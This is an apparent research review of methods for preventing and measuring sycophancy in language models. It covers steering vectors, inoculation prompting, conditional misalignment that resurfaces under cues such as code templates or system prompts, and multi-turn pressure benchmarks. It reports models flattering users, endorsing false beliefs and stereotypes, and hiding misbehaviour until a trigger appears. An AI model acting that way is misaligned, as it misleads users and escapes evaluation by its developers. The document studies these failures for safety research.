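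Experiments with an "evil" vector suggest that supplying a trait during training can also block learning that the developer wants. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5‑7B on subtly harmful answers in four fields. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, and adding the vector during training reduced these by 96.6% on average. With insecure code, the model still learned the narrow task. With bad legal advice, it learned less of the task, and harmful answers within the field fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. That reduction is desirable for bad legal advice, but the researchers point out that a provider may want to let customers teach a model unusual behaviour within one field.

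Reinforcement learning was a more serious problem. On school maths questions, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. When the "evil" vector was added during training, accuracy stayed at 66.0% at low strength and fell to 38.3% at high strength. The method may have failed because the model was learning from answers it wrote while steered. OpenAI blamed GPT‑4o's sycophancy partly on a reward, so developers would most want to prevent the trait in this kind of training. A sycophancy vector might interfere less with maths than an "evil" one, but neither the post nor the audit tried one in reinforcement learning.

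### Asking for the behaviour in the prompt

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with words. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. Two teams developed the technique at the same time.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on sycophancy. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B Instruct on 1,000 conversations in which a user proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and asked whether it was right. The model learned to praise the user, confirm the answer and then work through the solution. This taught it to solve such problems, but also to confirm wrong answers.

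Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts made the trained model confirm wrong answers less often, on these problems and other kinds. Its accuracy at finding the divisor fell slightly. Warning the model during testing that the user might be wrong, without changing the training, helped only a little.

The instruction lost much of its effect when it began with "Respond" instead of "Behave". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but they did not reduce agreement with wrong answers and sometimes increased it. This is further evidence that flattery and agreement are separate behaviours.

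Wichers and colleagues offer a rough model of why the technique works. Let T be the amount of a trait that the model shows, and T* the amount in the training answers. Training with the inoculation prompt changes the trait, as measured later without the prompt, by

ΔT = k (T* − T_prompt),

where T_prompt is how much of the trait the original model already shows when given the prompt. The factor k measures how well a change learned with the prompt carries over to conversations without it. Suppose a model agrees with 10% of wrong claims, the training answers would teach it to agree with 90%, and the inoculation prompt alone raises its agreement to 80%. If k is 1, training adds only 10 points, and the model ends up agreeing with 20%.

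This is the same subtraction as s − α, and the researchers note that their model also covers interventions on activations. In a test with GPT‑4.1 mini and eight traits, k was close to 1. The formula predicts that prompts which elicit more of a trait should inoculate better. For sycophancy, the correlation was only moderate, at 0.57. Prompts that produced no extra sycophancy never inoculated against it, but three that produced a lot also worked poorly.

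The formula also implies that an instruction eliciting a desirable trait along with the undesirable one will stop the model from learning either. When the researchers wanted GPT‑4.1 mini to learn empathy without playfulness, a prompt asking for playful replies prevented both, because playful replies also tend to be empathetic. A prompt that tells a model to believe the user might likewise stop it from learning to take a user's correct suggestion seriously.

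The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), attributes the effect to surprise. The team fine-tuned GPT‑4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model usually replied in English and often in capitals. The instruction had made the Spanish unsurprising, so training put little pressure on the model to use Spanish in general.

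A two-stage experiment supports this explanation. The team first taught Qwen2.5‑7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well, so the explanation is incomplete.

Neither explanation implies that the model has lost the trait. If training succeeds, the model shows the trait at its full level T* whenever the inoculation prompt is present, because the training answers show it at that level. Tan and colleagues found that system prompts could still bring out inoculated traits fairly easily, which is why they distinguish the technique from unlearning. Wichers and colleagues retested their sycophancy models with the instruction to behave as if the user's solution were correct, and the inoculated models complied about as much as models trained without inoculation.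 This is reassuring in that inoculation had not made the models easier to push into agreement, but it also shows that the improvement was confined to prompts without the instruction.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Prompts that tell a model to behave as if a wrong answer were right are unusual. The problem would be more serious if ordinary prompts could have the same effect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for such ordinary prompts in *Conditional misalignment*, though they studied emergent misalignment rather than sycophancy. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, also misbehaves on unrelated subjects, for example by giving dangerous advice or expressing hatred of some group.

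The team first tried the simplest remedy, diluting the bad data. They fine-tuned GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless conversations, then asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly. They asked each question both on its own and with a system prompt instructing the model to fill in a code template and write its answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

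| Model | Insecure code in the data | Plain questions | With code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT‑4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT‑4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT‑4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was good conversations, GPT‑4o showed almost no misbehaviour on the plain questions. With the template, reducing the insecure code from 90% to 20% barely changed GPT‑4o's behaviour. The misbehaviour was also broad, since it appeared even though the template asked for nothing harmful and the questions were not about code.

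The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. GPT‑4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user said the same about a road trip.

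Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reduces its loss both by changing the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Examples of good behaviour from other contexts counteract the general change but do little to undo the context-specific tendencies.

### Good data afterwards

A developer who discovered the problem after training might fine-tune the model again on good conversations. The team did this with models trained entirely on insecure code. After 10,000 good examples, GPT‑4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the code template. GPT‑4o without any fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

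The paper presents this as misalignment that survived the treatment, which is strictly true, but it is the paper's weakest evidence for a hidden trait. The 0.41% rate amounts to about ten of 2,400 answers (100 from each of three models to each of eight questions), and most of the ten came from two of the questions. The result is also the paper's most encouraging one for developers. Earlier research had found misaligned answers in coding contexts about 65% of the time in GPT‑4o trained on insecure code alone. The order of training seems to matter a great deal. Mixing good examples in with the bad ones left a rate above 22%, while training on 10,000 good examples afterwards nearly eliminated misaligned answers, although insecure code still made up more than a third of everything the model had trained on.

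### Cues from the inoculation prompt

Inoculation prompts also created cues that triggered misalignment. The team trained GPT‑4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which Tan and colleagues had found to prevent most emergent misalignment. When tested without a system prompt, the models again appeared much better aligned. But benign system prompts, including one that told the model to be a truth-seeking AI, led to misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT‑4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. Any system prompt may have resembled the training context enough to act as a cue.

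In a more extreme case, GPT‑4.1 was fine-tuned on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 that gave it preferences and biographical details matching Adolf Hitler's. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those 90 examples. Inoculating it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" stopped or nearly stopped this in most runs when there was no system prompt. With the inoculation prompt present, the inoculated model called itself Hitler almost every time, far more often than the uninoculated model. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often had this effect.

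These results varied widely between training runs. With one loosely related prompt, some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others made the claim 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues describe the two outcomes as examples of what can happen, which seems right.

### When the data come from the model itself

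In the experiments with insecure code, the model was trained on answers it had not written, without the reasoning behind them. When companies use reinforcement learning, they usually train a model on its own answers and reasoning. The team therefore built a dataset of trivia questions with confident, obviously false answers. In one version, GPT‑4.1 wrote the answers itself under the inoculation prompt, which makes the data "on-policy". In the other, a different model, Qwen3‑32B, wrote them.

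When tested with the inoculation prompt, GPT‑4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own data, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Training on its own data also eliminated misaligned answers under a similar but harmless prompt and under one with the opposite meaning. This fits the surprise explanation, because a model should learn little from answers it would have given anyway. Training on its own data also helped DeepSeek‑V3.1 substantially, but it did not help Qwen3‑32B.

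Misalignment also fell when the model that produced the training answers reasoned first. With the inoculation prompt present, DeepSeek‑V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on false answers that another model had produced without reasoning. The rate was 3.1% when that other model reasoned first and the training data included its reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning provides an innocent explanation for the false answers, such as that the user wanted a wrong answer. However, the rate was already 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers that followed it. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than seeing the reasoning, perhaps the content of those answers or the format that the deleted reasoning left behind.

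Dubiński and colleagues still think these interventions can be worth using. They warn mainly against treating a clean result on a standard test as proof that the misbehaviour is gone. The interventions often eliminate misbehaviour in ordinary conversations. They also usually make it rarer when a cue is present, although the Hitler example is an exception. Misbehaviour on a prompt that nobody uses may be acceptable if the model behaves better everywhere else. The paper also cites research by Anthropic in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning. Anthropic has since begun to use the technique in training its Claude models.

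### What carries over to sycophancy

The proposed mechanism does not require malicious behaviour. If a model can learn to misbehave mainly in code templates, it could presumably learn to flatter mainly in the contexts where its training data contained flattery. For example, if most of the sycophantic examples in a large dataset came from people sharing their poems, the model might praise every poem it saw but show no increase in sycophancy on trivia questions. Gupta and colleagues found a related pattern after consistency training, whose effect depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt.

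These results may not carry over to sycophancy, because sycophancy is already present in base models. Emergent misalignment is almost absent from the original models, so when it appears after a cue, it must have come from the fine-tuning. But if a model agrees with a user in some special context after preventative training, it may be doing what it did before. Only a comparison with the original model in the same context could show that the training had added a hidden tendency.

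Nearly every sycophancy test includes a stated opinion, which is the usual cue for sycophancy. This makes a general tendency to defer easier to detect than a trait that appears only when, for example, a question about world history is placed in a Python template, which no one would think to test. But using a stated opinion as the inoculation prompt is risky, because users state opinions too. Some of the prompts that Wichers and colleagues used consisted only of a statement such as "The above solution is correct", which a confident user might also write. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, prompts that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt sometimes brought the behaviour back. A model inoculated with such a statement might therefore resist sycophancy when a user asks whether an answer is right, but defer when the user insists that it is. An instruction that no ordinary user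 would write should be safer, provided it elicits enough sycophancy for inoculation to work.

Preventative steering has not had the same test. Dubiński and colleagues left it out because companies do not commonly use it in production, and Tang and colleagues looked for changes in refusal, not for contexts that might bring the trait back. The closest evidence comes from Kaczér and colleagues, who asked each of the eight questions in three formats. After training on insecure code with the "evil" vector, their model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time on average, the same as before training. Even if all of those answers came from one format, that format's rate would be only about 0.24%. This is a good sign if one of the formats resembled the coding tasks, but otherwise it is weak evidence about hidden cues.

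A vector may have one advantage over a prompt, since it contains no words for a model to associate with the behaviour. But the subject or format of the training examples could still become a cue. Prompts that ask for a trait also move activations along its vector, because researchers use such prompts to find the vector. A user who pleads for agreement might therefore partly recreate the conditions under which the model was trained to agree.

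One could test this by fine-tuning a model on sycophantic replies about a single subject, with and without the vector, and then measuring its agreement with mistaken users on that subject and on others. Some users should only ask for an opinion, and others should press for agreement. After training, the researchers should also add the vector at several strengths to both the preventatively trained model and the original model, because the vector would make the original more sycophantic too. If the preventatively trained model reached the same level of agreement at a much lower strength than the original, that would mean it had learned the trait but showed it only under certain conditions.

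## Retesting reduced sycophancy with new wording, roles and longer pressure

If a fine-tuned model shows a trait only in certain contexts, a test outside those contexts will miss it. Researchers can therefore retest for sycophancy under different conditions, by rewording the user's opinion, giving the user or the model a different role, or having the user press the point for longer.

A failure under new conditions counts as resurfacing only if the model had shown less sycophancy on the original test after treatment. An untreated assistant that gives in after twelve rounds of pressure has a weakness, but its failure isn't evidence about any treatment.

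The retest should also include the untreated model. Suppose a treatment cuts the share of wrong suggestions a model accepts from 60% to 10%, but the treated model accepts 50% under a new wording. If the untreated model also accepts 50%, the treatment has no effect under that wording. If the untreated model accepts 90%, the treatment has partly carried over. If it accepts 30%, the treatment has made the model worse. Consistency training on outputs did this to Llama when Gupta and colleagues moved the suggestion to the end of the prompt.

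### Trained on pushback, tested on stated opinions

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy under Pressure*, trained models to resist a user who disputes a correct answer. Their method, Pressure-Tune, uses 11,190 dialogues built from the ARC science questions. In each dialogue, the model answers correctly and the user replies that a wrong option must be right. The model learns to explain why that option is wrong and to repeat its answer. A stronger model, given the correct answer in its prompt, wrote the explanations.

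The researchers tested the models on new ARC questions in two ways. In one test, the user named a wrong option after the model had answered, as in training. In the other, the question included the user's wrong opinion, such as "I am a geographer, and I believe the answer is B". The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model did not adopt the user's wrong answer.

| Model | Reply to its answer, before | After training | Opinion in the question, before | After training |
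|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7 | 60.3 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 82.9 | 7.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.6 | 85.3 | 70.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5 | 54.6 | 58.1 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.4 | 93.0 | 31.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3 | 95.7 | 74.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.8 | 78.3 | 65.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.8 | 33.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 |

This comparison meets the rule for resurfacing. Before training, Llama 3 8B accepted almost every wrong suggestion made in reply to its answer, and training reduced that to about 40%. When the same suggestion came with the question, the trained model still accepted it about two-thirds of the time, not much less than before. In all eight models, training eliminated a smaller share of the wrong suggestions the model had originally accepted when they came with the question than when they came in reply to its answer. The improvement carried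 over best in Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhang and colleagues argue that both kinds of yielding share a behavioural cause, because untreated models that resist one tend to resist the other. Their training results suggest otherwise, since training that changed a shared cause should have reduced both to a similar degree. However, the two tests differ in timing, wording and sometimes the user's claimed expertise, so the results don't show which of these differences mattered.

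A model's measured resistance can also rise just because the model has got worse. A model that chose among four options at random would avoid the user's option 75% of the time. For comparison, the team tested one variant of an earlier method called pinpoint tuning, which raised Llama 3 8B's resistance to opinions in the question from 26.3% to 72.6% but cut its accuracy without any pressure from 79.3% to 34.0%. Pressure-Tune largely avoids this problem. Its biggest loss of accuracy was 3.5 points, in Llama 3.1 8B.

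The team says the trained models also improved substantially on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions. This is evidence that the effect extends to harder questions, though the forms of pressure were the same as before. It is weaker evidence of truthfulness, because Llama 3.1 8B answered only 27% of these questions correctly before training, about the same as guessing. If it resisted the user, it would usually be defending a wrong answer.

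The paper also claims that the trained models still respond to valid feedback, but the user is never right in its main tests. Every training dialogue rewards the model for keeping its first answer. Ma and colleagues found that this kind of training often made models less willing to correct mistakes when shown evidence.

### Open and hedged agreement

A treatment can also change which kinds of sycophancy remain on the original test. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) checked for this after steering Qwen2.5‑7B. Each prompt comes with a principled reply and a sycophantic one, and the model has to pick the better one. In one example, a manager asks whether to write a positive review for an employee who did poor work while going through a divorce. The sycophantic reply praises the manager's empathy and recommends the positive review.

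The team computed a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations for right and wrong choices on 45 prompts, then tested it on 45 others. Steering raised the model's accuracy from 66.7% to a reported 75.8%. Emotional reassurance fell from 46.7% to 18.2% of its mistakes, while hedged agreement, which avoids open disagreement by being vague, rose from 26.7% to 63.6%.

These percentages are based on small counts. They imply that total mistakes fell from 15 to 11, with emotional mistakes falling from seven to two and hedged ones rising from four to seven. (Eleven mistakes out of 45 would give an accuracy of 75.6%, so the reported figure may contain a misprint.) The increase of three hedged mistakes could easily be due to chance.

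The model also classified its own mistakes. If the vector was active during that step, it could have changed the labels as well as the choices, and the model might have relabelled some "emotional" mistakes as "hedged". Independent labels for each prompt, before and after steering, would show whether this happened. Even if the shift is real, these mistakes remained on the same kind of test and are not sycophancy that resurfaced. They would still matter to a developer, because a benchmark that counts only enthusiastic agreement would overstate the improvement.

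### Telling a model not to be sycophantic

Pandey and colleagues also wrote a separate instruction for each of several models, aimed at the mistakes that model made most often. Most of the models did worse or no better. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on 75 prompts fell from 93.3% to 61.3%, or from five mistakes to 29. Mixtral answered one more prompt correctly. GPT‑OSS 120B's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 22.7%, but its low scores came mainly from answers in the wrong format.

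Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found a similar problem with a much simpler instruction. They gave six models debatable yes-or-no questions, each followed by a hint that the answer was yes or that it was no. The hints contained no evidence. Their score is

S = log₁₀ [P(yes | hint towards yes) / P(yes | hint towards no)].

If a model answers yes to 60% of questions after the first kind of hint and 6% after the second, S is 1. A model that ignores the hints scores 0, and one that goes against them has a negative score. (The researchers add a very small constant to both probabilities so that the score stays finite.)

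The wording of the hint made a large difference even without any treatment. When the hint was "It is certainly the case", or its negation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.18, meaning it was about 15 times as likely to say yes after the positive hint. Adding "isn't it?" or "is it?" changed the score to −0.53, while phrasing the hint as a command, "Consider that it is certainly the case", raised it from 1.18 to 1.47. The same model could therefore appear highly sycophantic or contrary on a benchmark depending on a couple of words. However, some of the negative hints are odd. "It is certainly not the case, is it?" can be read as a request for reassurance or as a sign of doubt.

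The simple treatment was an instruction to each model not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence its answer. The instruction reduced the effect of the hints in some models but increased it in Llama 4 Scout, and made Claude Haiku 4.5 go against the user. It worked least well when the user sounded certain.

The other treatment added ten worked examples. In each, the model considers what it would answer if the user had hinted the opposite, then if the user had given no hint, before deciding. The table gives average scores across sentence forms when the user sounded certain.

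| Model | Untreated | With counterfactual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |

Four models ended up close to zero, but Gemma was still swayed and Haiku still went against the user. At medium certainty, the treatment moved Haiku from almost neutral to −0.24.

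Considering the opposite hint may not be what made the difference. The simple instruction required the models to answer in a single word, while the worked examples led them through five steps first. Lee's experiments with pushback suggest that letting a model reason before it answers can matter a lot by itself. A fair test would compare the worked examples with others that also have five reasoning steps but never mention the opposite hint.

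The averages may also hide failures. Untreated Sonnet's score of 0.46 combines strong agreement with some kinds of hint and opposition to others, and a treated model could score zero because its agreement and opposition cancel out.

Bhalla and Gligorić retested their treatment, using the same ten examples about public debates, by asking the models to judge moral conflicts from Reddit and to choose the better of two answers to a question. The treatment again reduced the effect of the hints in most models, but on the second task it made Haiku go against the hints and increased Gemma's agreement with them at medium certainty. When Sonnet was given real evidence along with the hints, it still responded to the evidence. Since both treatments are prompts, the original behaviour should return once a developer removes them.

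### What nobody seems to have retested

There is little evidence on whether the reduction in sycophancy holds under paraphrase. In *SWAY*, the hints in the ten worked examples are statements and questions, many with the same wording as the test. None is a command, so commands were a new form of pressure for the treated models. They were also the most reliable trigger in the untreated models. Separate scores for commands would have made a good paraphrase test, but the main results average them with the other forms.

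There seems to be no evidence on role-play. Zhang and colleagues sometimes gave the user a profession, but they did not ask the trained model to play a role, such as a supportive friend or an adoring fan. Neither *Beacon* nor *SWAY* tested this. Buchan compared a friendly prompt with a neutral one while steering, but the neutral prompt alone had removed most of the sycophancy. The opposite test, treating a model under a neutral prompt and then having it act as a friend, would be more informative. It might also reveal triggers that resemble training data, because people mostly flatter each other in particular social roles.

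No one seems to have published long conversations with both a treated model and its untreated counterpart, either. The best evidence on lasting pressure comes from models as their developers released them.

### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who holds a mistaken belief and never gives it up. This simulated user reads each reply, picks one of 24 tactics, most of them common fallacies, and writes a new one-sentence challenge. The conversation ends after 25 turns or when the tested model "collapses" by stating the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and judged the replies. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 88% of a sample.

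In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that sensors in the road detect metal, and maintained this until turn 12, when it agreed with the user. In its reasoning before that reply, the model called agreement a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply didn't include one.

The table shows the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by a given turn. Each model had 100 conversations about false factual beliefs and 100 that began with a question based on a stereotype.

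| Model | False beliefs, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT‑5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

In a five-turn test, GPT‑5.6 Terra would never have endorsed a stereotype, but after 25 turns it had done so in a fifth of conversations. Gemini and DeepSeek would have seemed equally likely to accept false beliefs in the same short test, but a clear gap between them had opened by turn 10.

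For each model, the figures for false beliefs include two to eight conversations in which the model didn't state the correct position even at the start. Those are failures of knowledge, but leaving them out would barely change the trend. The strict definition of collapse, on the other hand, can make the figures too low. In one stereotype conversation, a reply advised a traveller to act as if everyone in the country were out to get them, but it didn't count as a collapse because it never asserted the stereotype itself.

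Both the length of the test and the choice of simulated user affected the results. When the team replaced the adaptive user with a fixed script from an earlier benchmark, DeepSeek collapsed in 20% of conversations by turn 5, compared with 50% under the adaptive user. With a weaker model as the user, the rate after 25 turns fell from 92% to 75%. A short scripted test can therefore miss most of the failures that a persistent and inventive user would produce.

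The model's position weakened after 44% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20% to 26% for the other kinds of tactic. This difference does not reliably show how well each tactic works, because the simulated user chose its tactics in response to the conversation and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

For the models that show their reasoning, Tang and colleagues checked whether the correct position still appeared there when the model collapsed. It did in 83% of DeepSeek's collapses on false beliefs and in half of Sonnet's. Tang and colleagues conclude that a model chooses to please the user, but the reasoning shows only that the model produced the correct fact and then contradicted it in its reply, not what caused the reply.

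The *SPINE* results suggest that a retest should continue past one or two challenges, because a treatment that looks successful at that point could still fail by the tenth. They don't show that sycophancy returned after being reduced. The developers may have trained the four models in the table to be less sycophantic, but *SPINE* has no earlier versions of them and no first test that showed a reduction. It did include the base version of a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, but that version often just repeated itself, so it can't serve as a baseline for the later ones.

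### The pull of a claim and the firmness of an answer

A treated model might fail later because the treatment only strengthened its preference for its own answer, as later training mostly did in the models Yao and colleagues tested. The rate of changed answers depends on both the strength of this preference and the influence of the user's claim, so it can't separate the two.

To separate the two, the researchers sorted the questions each model answered correctly into five equal groups by the size of its lead. The lead grew several-fold from the loosest group to the firmest, but the push from "I think the answer is X" varied by a factor of two or three at most. The rate of changed answers fell steeply across the groups, so it mostly measured how firmly the model held its answer.

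Greater accuracy does not explain the extra firmness. Accuracy on MMLU changed by only a few points between base models and their released versions, but the released versions gave their favoured answer a median probability of at least 89%, well above their accuracy. A wider margin between the favoured answer and the alternatives makes a model harder to sway, so it resists valid corrections as well as bad advice.

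Compared with a neutral mention of the same option, a user's opinion or a professor's statement shifted the base models' answers by about one unit of log-odds at most. Later training raised this shift to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it about the same in Llama 3.1.

The neutral mention, "One of the listed options is B", moved answers toward B at least half as much as a professor's endorsement did, and between a third and three-quarters as much as a user who insisted on B. Some of the shift therefore comes from having the letter in the prompt and would remain even in a model with no inclination to defer. Anyone retesting a treated model should subtract this part before estimating how much deference is left.

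A simple calculation shows why it matters which quantity a treatment changes. Suppose a model's correct answer leads by 2 units and each challenge takes away 3, so the model gives in at the first challenge. We also have to assume that the effects of successive challenges add up, because Yao and colleagues tested no more than two turns.

| Treatment | Lead | Push per challenge | Challenges resisted |
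|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Firmer answers | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Weaker push | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 0.5 | 9 |

After one challenge, both treatments look completely successful. A second challenge makes the model with firmer answers give in, because two pushes of 3 exceed its lead of 5. The model with the weaker push still leads by half a unit after three challenges and loses its lead at the fourth. A conversation in *SPINE* contains up to 24 challenges. A model with a lead of 2 would need a push below about 0.08 to resist them all, and a model with a push of 3 would need a lead of more than 72. Under this assumption, a developer who wants a model to withstand a long argument has to reduce the push almost to nothing, because the lead cannot realistically be raised enough.

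Real conversations may not follow this arithmetic. Repeating a claim might add less each time, or every small concession might make the next one easier. The results in *SPINE* don't settle whether either happens. After five turns, GPT‑5.6 Terra still held the correct position in 75 of its conversations about false beliefs. Of these, 20 collapsed in the next five turns, then 8, 5 and 7 in the three periods after that. If every position had the same lead and every challenge the same push, all the conversations would have collapsed on the same turn. The collapses could have slowed because the model held some positions much more firmly than others, or because later challenges had less effect.

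Yao and colleagues' two-turn results are another reason not to rely on firmness. When the user named another answer after the model had replied, every trained version of OLMo 2 abandoned all of its firmest answers, and the released versions of Mistral and Llama 3.1 abandoned nearly all of theirs. Qwen2.5 abandoned only about a quarter. Firmness helped more against "Are you sure?", which works largely through different attention heads, and the trained models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their firmest answers.

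Measuring how far an objection pushes a model towards another answer, before and after a treatment and on questions where its first answer has a similar lead, would be more informative than counting changed answers. Pressure-Tune, for instance, might have taught models to discount objections or only to keep their first answer, and the resistance rates fit both explanations.

### When sycophancy appears in training

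Developers are more likely to treat the underlying cause of sycophancy if they know which part of training produced it. Many researchers blame preference training, which rewards the responses people like best. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The models first learned to continue text, then to imitate example answers. Preference training came next, and two of the models then had further reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check.

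The team used three tests, in which higher percentages mean more sycophancy. The first challenged correct answers to maths and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The second measured agreement with users' opinions, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured how far the model protected users' self-image when they asked for advice.

| Test and model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
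|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Self-image, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Self-image, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
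| Self-image, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Models trained only on example answers already had at least 92% of their sycophancy score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The last stage of reinforcement learning produced the largest single increase in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, 11.7 points.

Base models often gave way in the rebuttal study, whereas Yao and colleagues found that they mostly keep their answers when challenged. The kind of challenge probably explains much of the difference. Yao and colleagues' finding concerned a bare objection. When the user named another answer, the base version of Llama 3.1 changed its answer on about half the questions. In the rebuttal study, the same base model, from which Tülu 3 was built, gave way to 59% of rebuttals, which could include justifications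 and citations.

Both studies attribute much of the change to the stage where models learn to imitate example answers. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the version of Tülu 3 from that stage was the most likely to back down when challenged, and preference training made it less likely to do so. OLMo 2 became more likely to back down at every stage.

Yang and colleagues report rates, so their scores have the weakness that Yao and colleagues describe. If preference training made answers firmer but also increased the user's influence on them, the rate could stay the same. Some scores, such as SmolLM3's 91.8% on opinions, also had little room to rise.

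The team looked for a source in the training data by building a sycophancy vector for each model with contrastive activation addition and measuring how strongly samples from each dataset activated it. Average activation was broadly similar for example answers and preference data, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model consisted of example answers.

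This is suggestive, but preference training learns from the difference between preferred and rejected responses, not from their average. The preferred responses activated the vector more than the rejected ones in all three model families, so preference training did favour the sycophantic direction to some extent. The highest-scoring datasets also tended to contain subjective text with words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the vector may partly measure a cheerful tone.

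Human preferences may also have influenced training earlier than the stages suggest, because other models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. The smaller models could have learned sycophancy by imitating those answers. Either way, a developer who corrected only the preference data would start with a model that already agreed with users' opinions 80 to 92% of the time.

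## What further training reveals about an earlier intervention

Developers usually keep training a model on new skills after treating it for sycophancy, and customers may fine-tune it on their own data. Sycophancy could return during this later training even if the new data doesn't teach the model to agree with anyone. Researchers can also use further training as a test, by checking whether sycophancy returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch.

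A quick return of sycophancy under further training means little without a comparison to a model that was never sycophantic, which might pick up the habit just as quickly. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a good control, using speech models. One model learned German, then switched to a second language. When retrained on German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had learned only the second language. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had learned a third language before the second, so the advantage didn't come merely from having changed languages before. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the model's earliest layers, which suggests that those layers held the traces of German.

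### Plot twists that came back

Jain, Kirk and colleagues introduced a version of this test, called reverse fine-tuning, in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They first trained small models to count letters in strings, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared one more time than a, so a model that could already count a only had to add one to that count.

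Many of the models seem to have more or less kept the old ability and added a step around it, which the team called a "wrapper". In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to improve their counting of a again. Further training on the original task also improved it. Models that had rarely counted b before fine-tuning relearned to count a perfectly in about 3,000 steps, while models that had originally learned to count only b needed 4,500.

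The team then moved to models that write simple children's stories and had learned to include features such as foreshadowing or a plot twist on request. They fine-tuned these models in three ways to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same final training to a model that had never seen a twist. Only one of the three methods had reduced twists to that model's starting level, so that method gives the fairest comparison. The table shows the share of stories with a twist during the final training.

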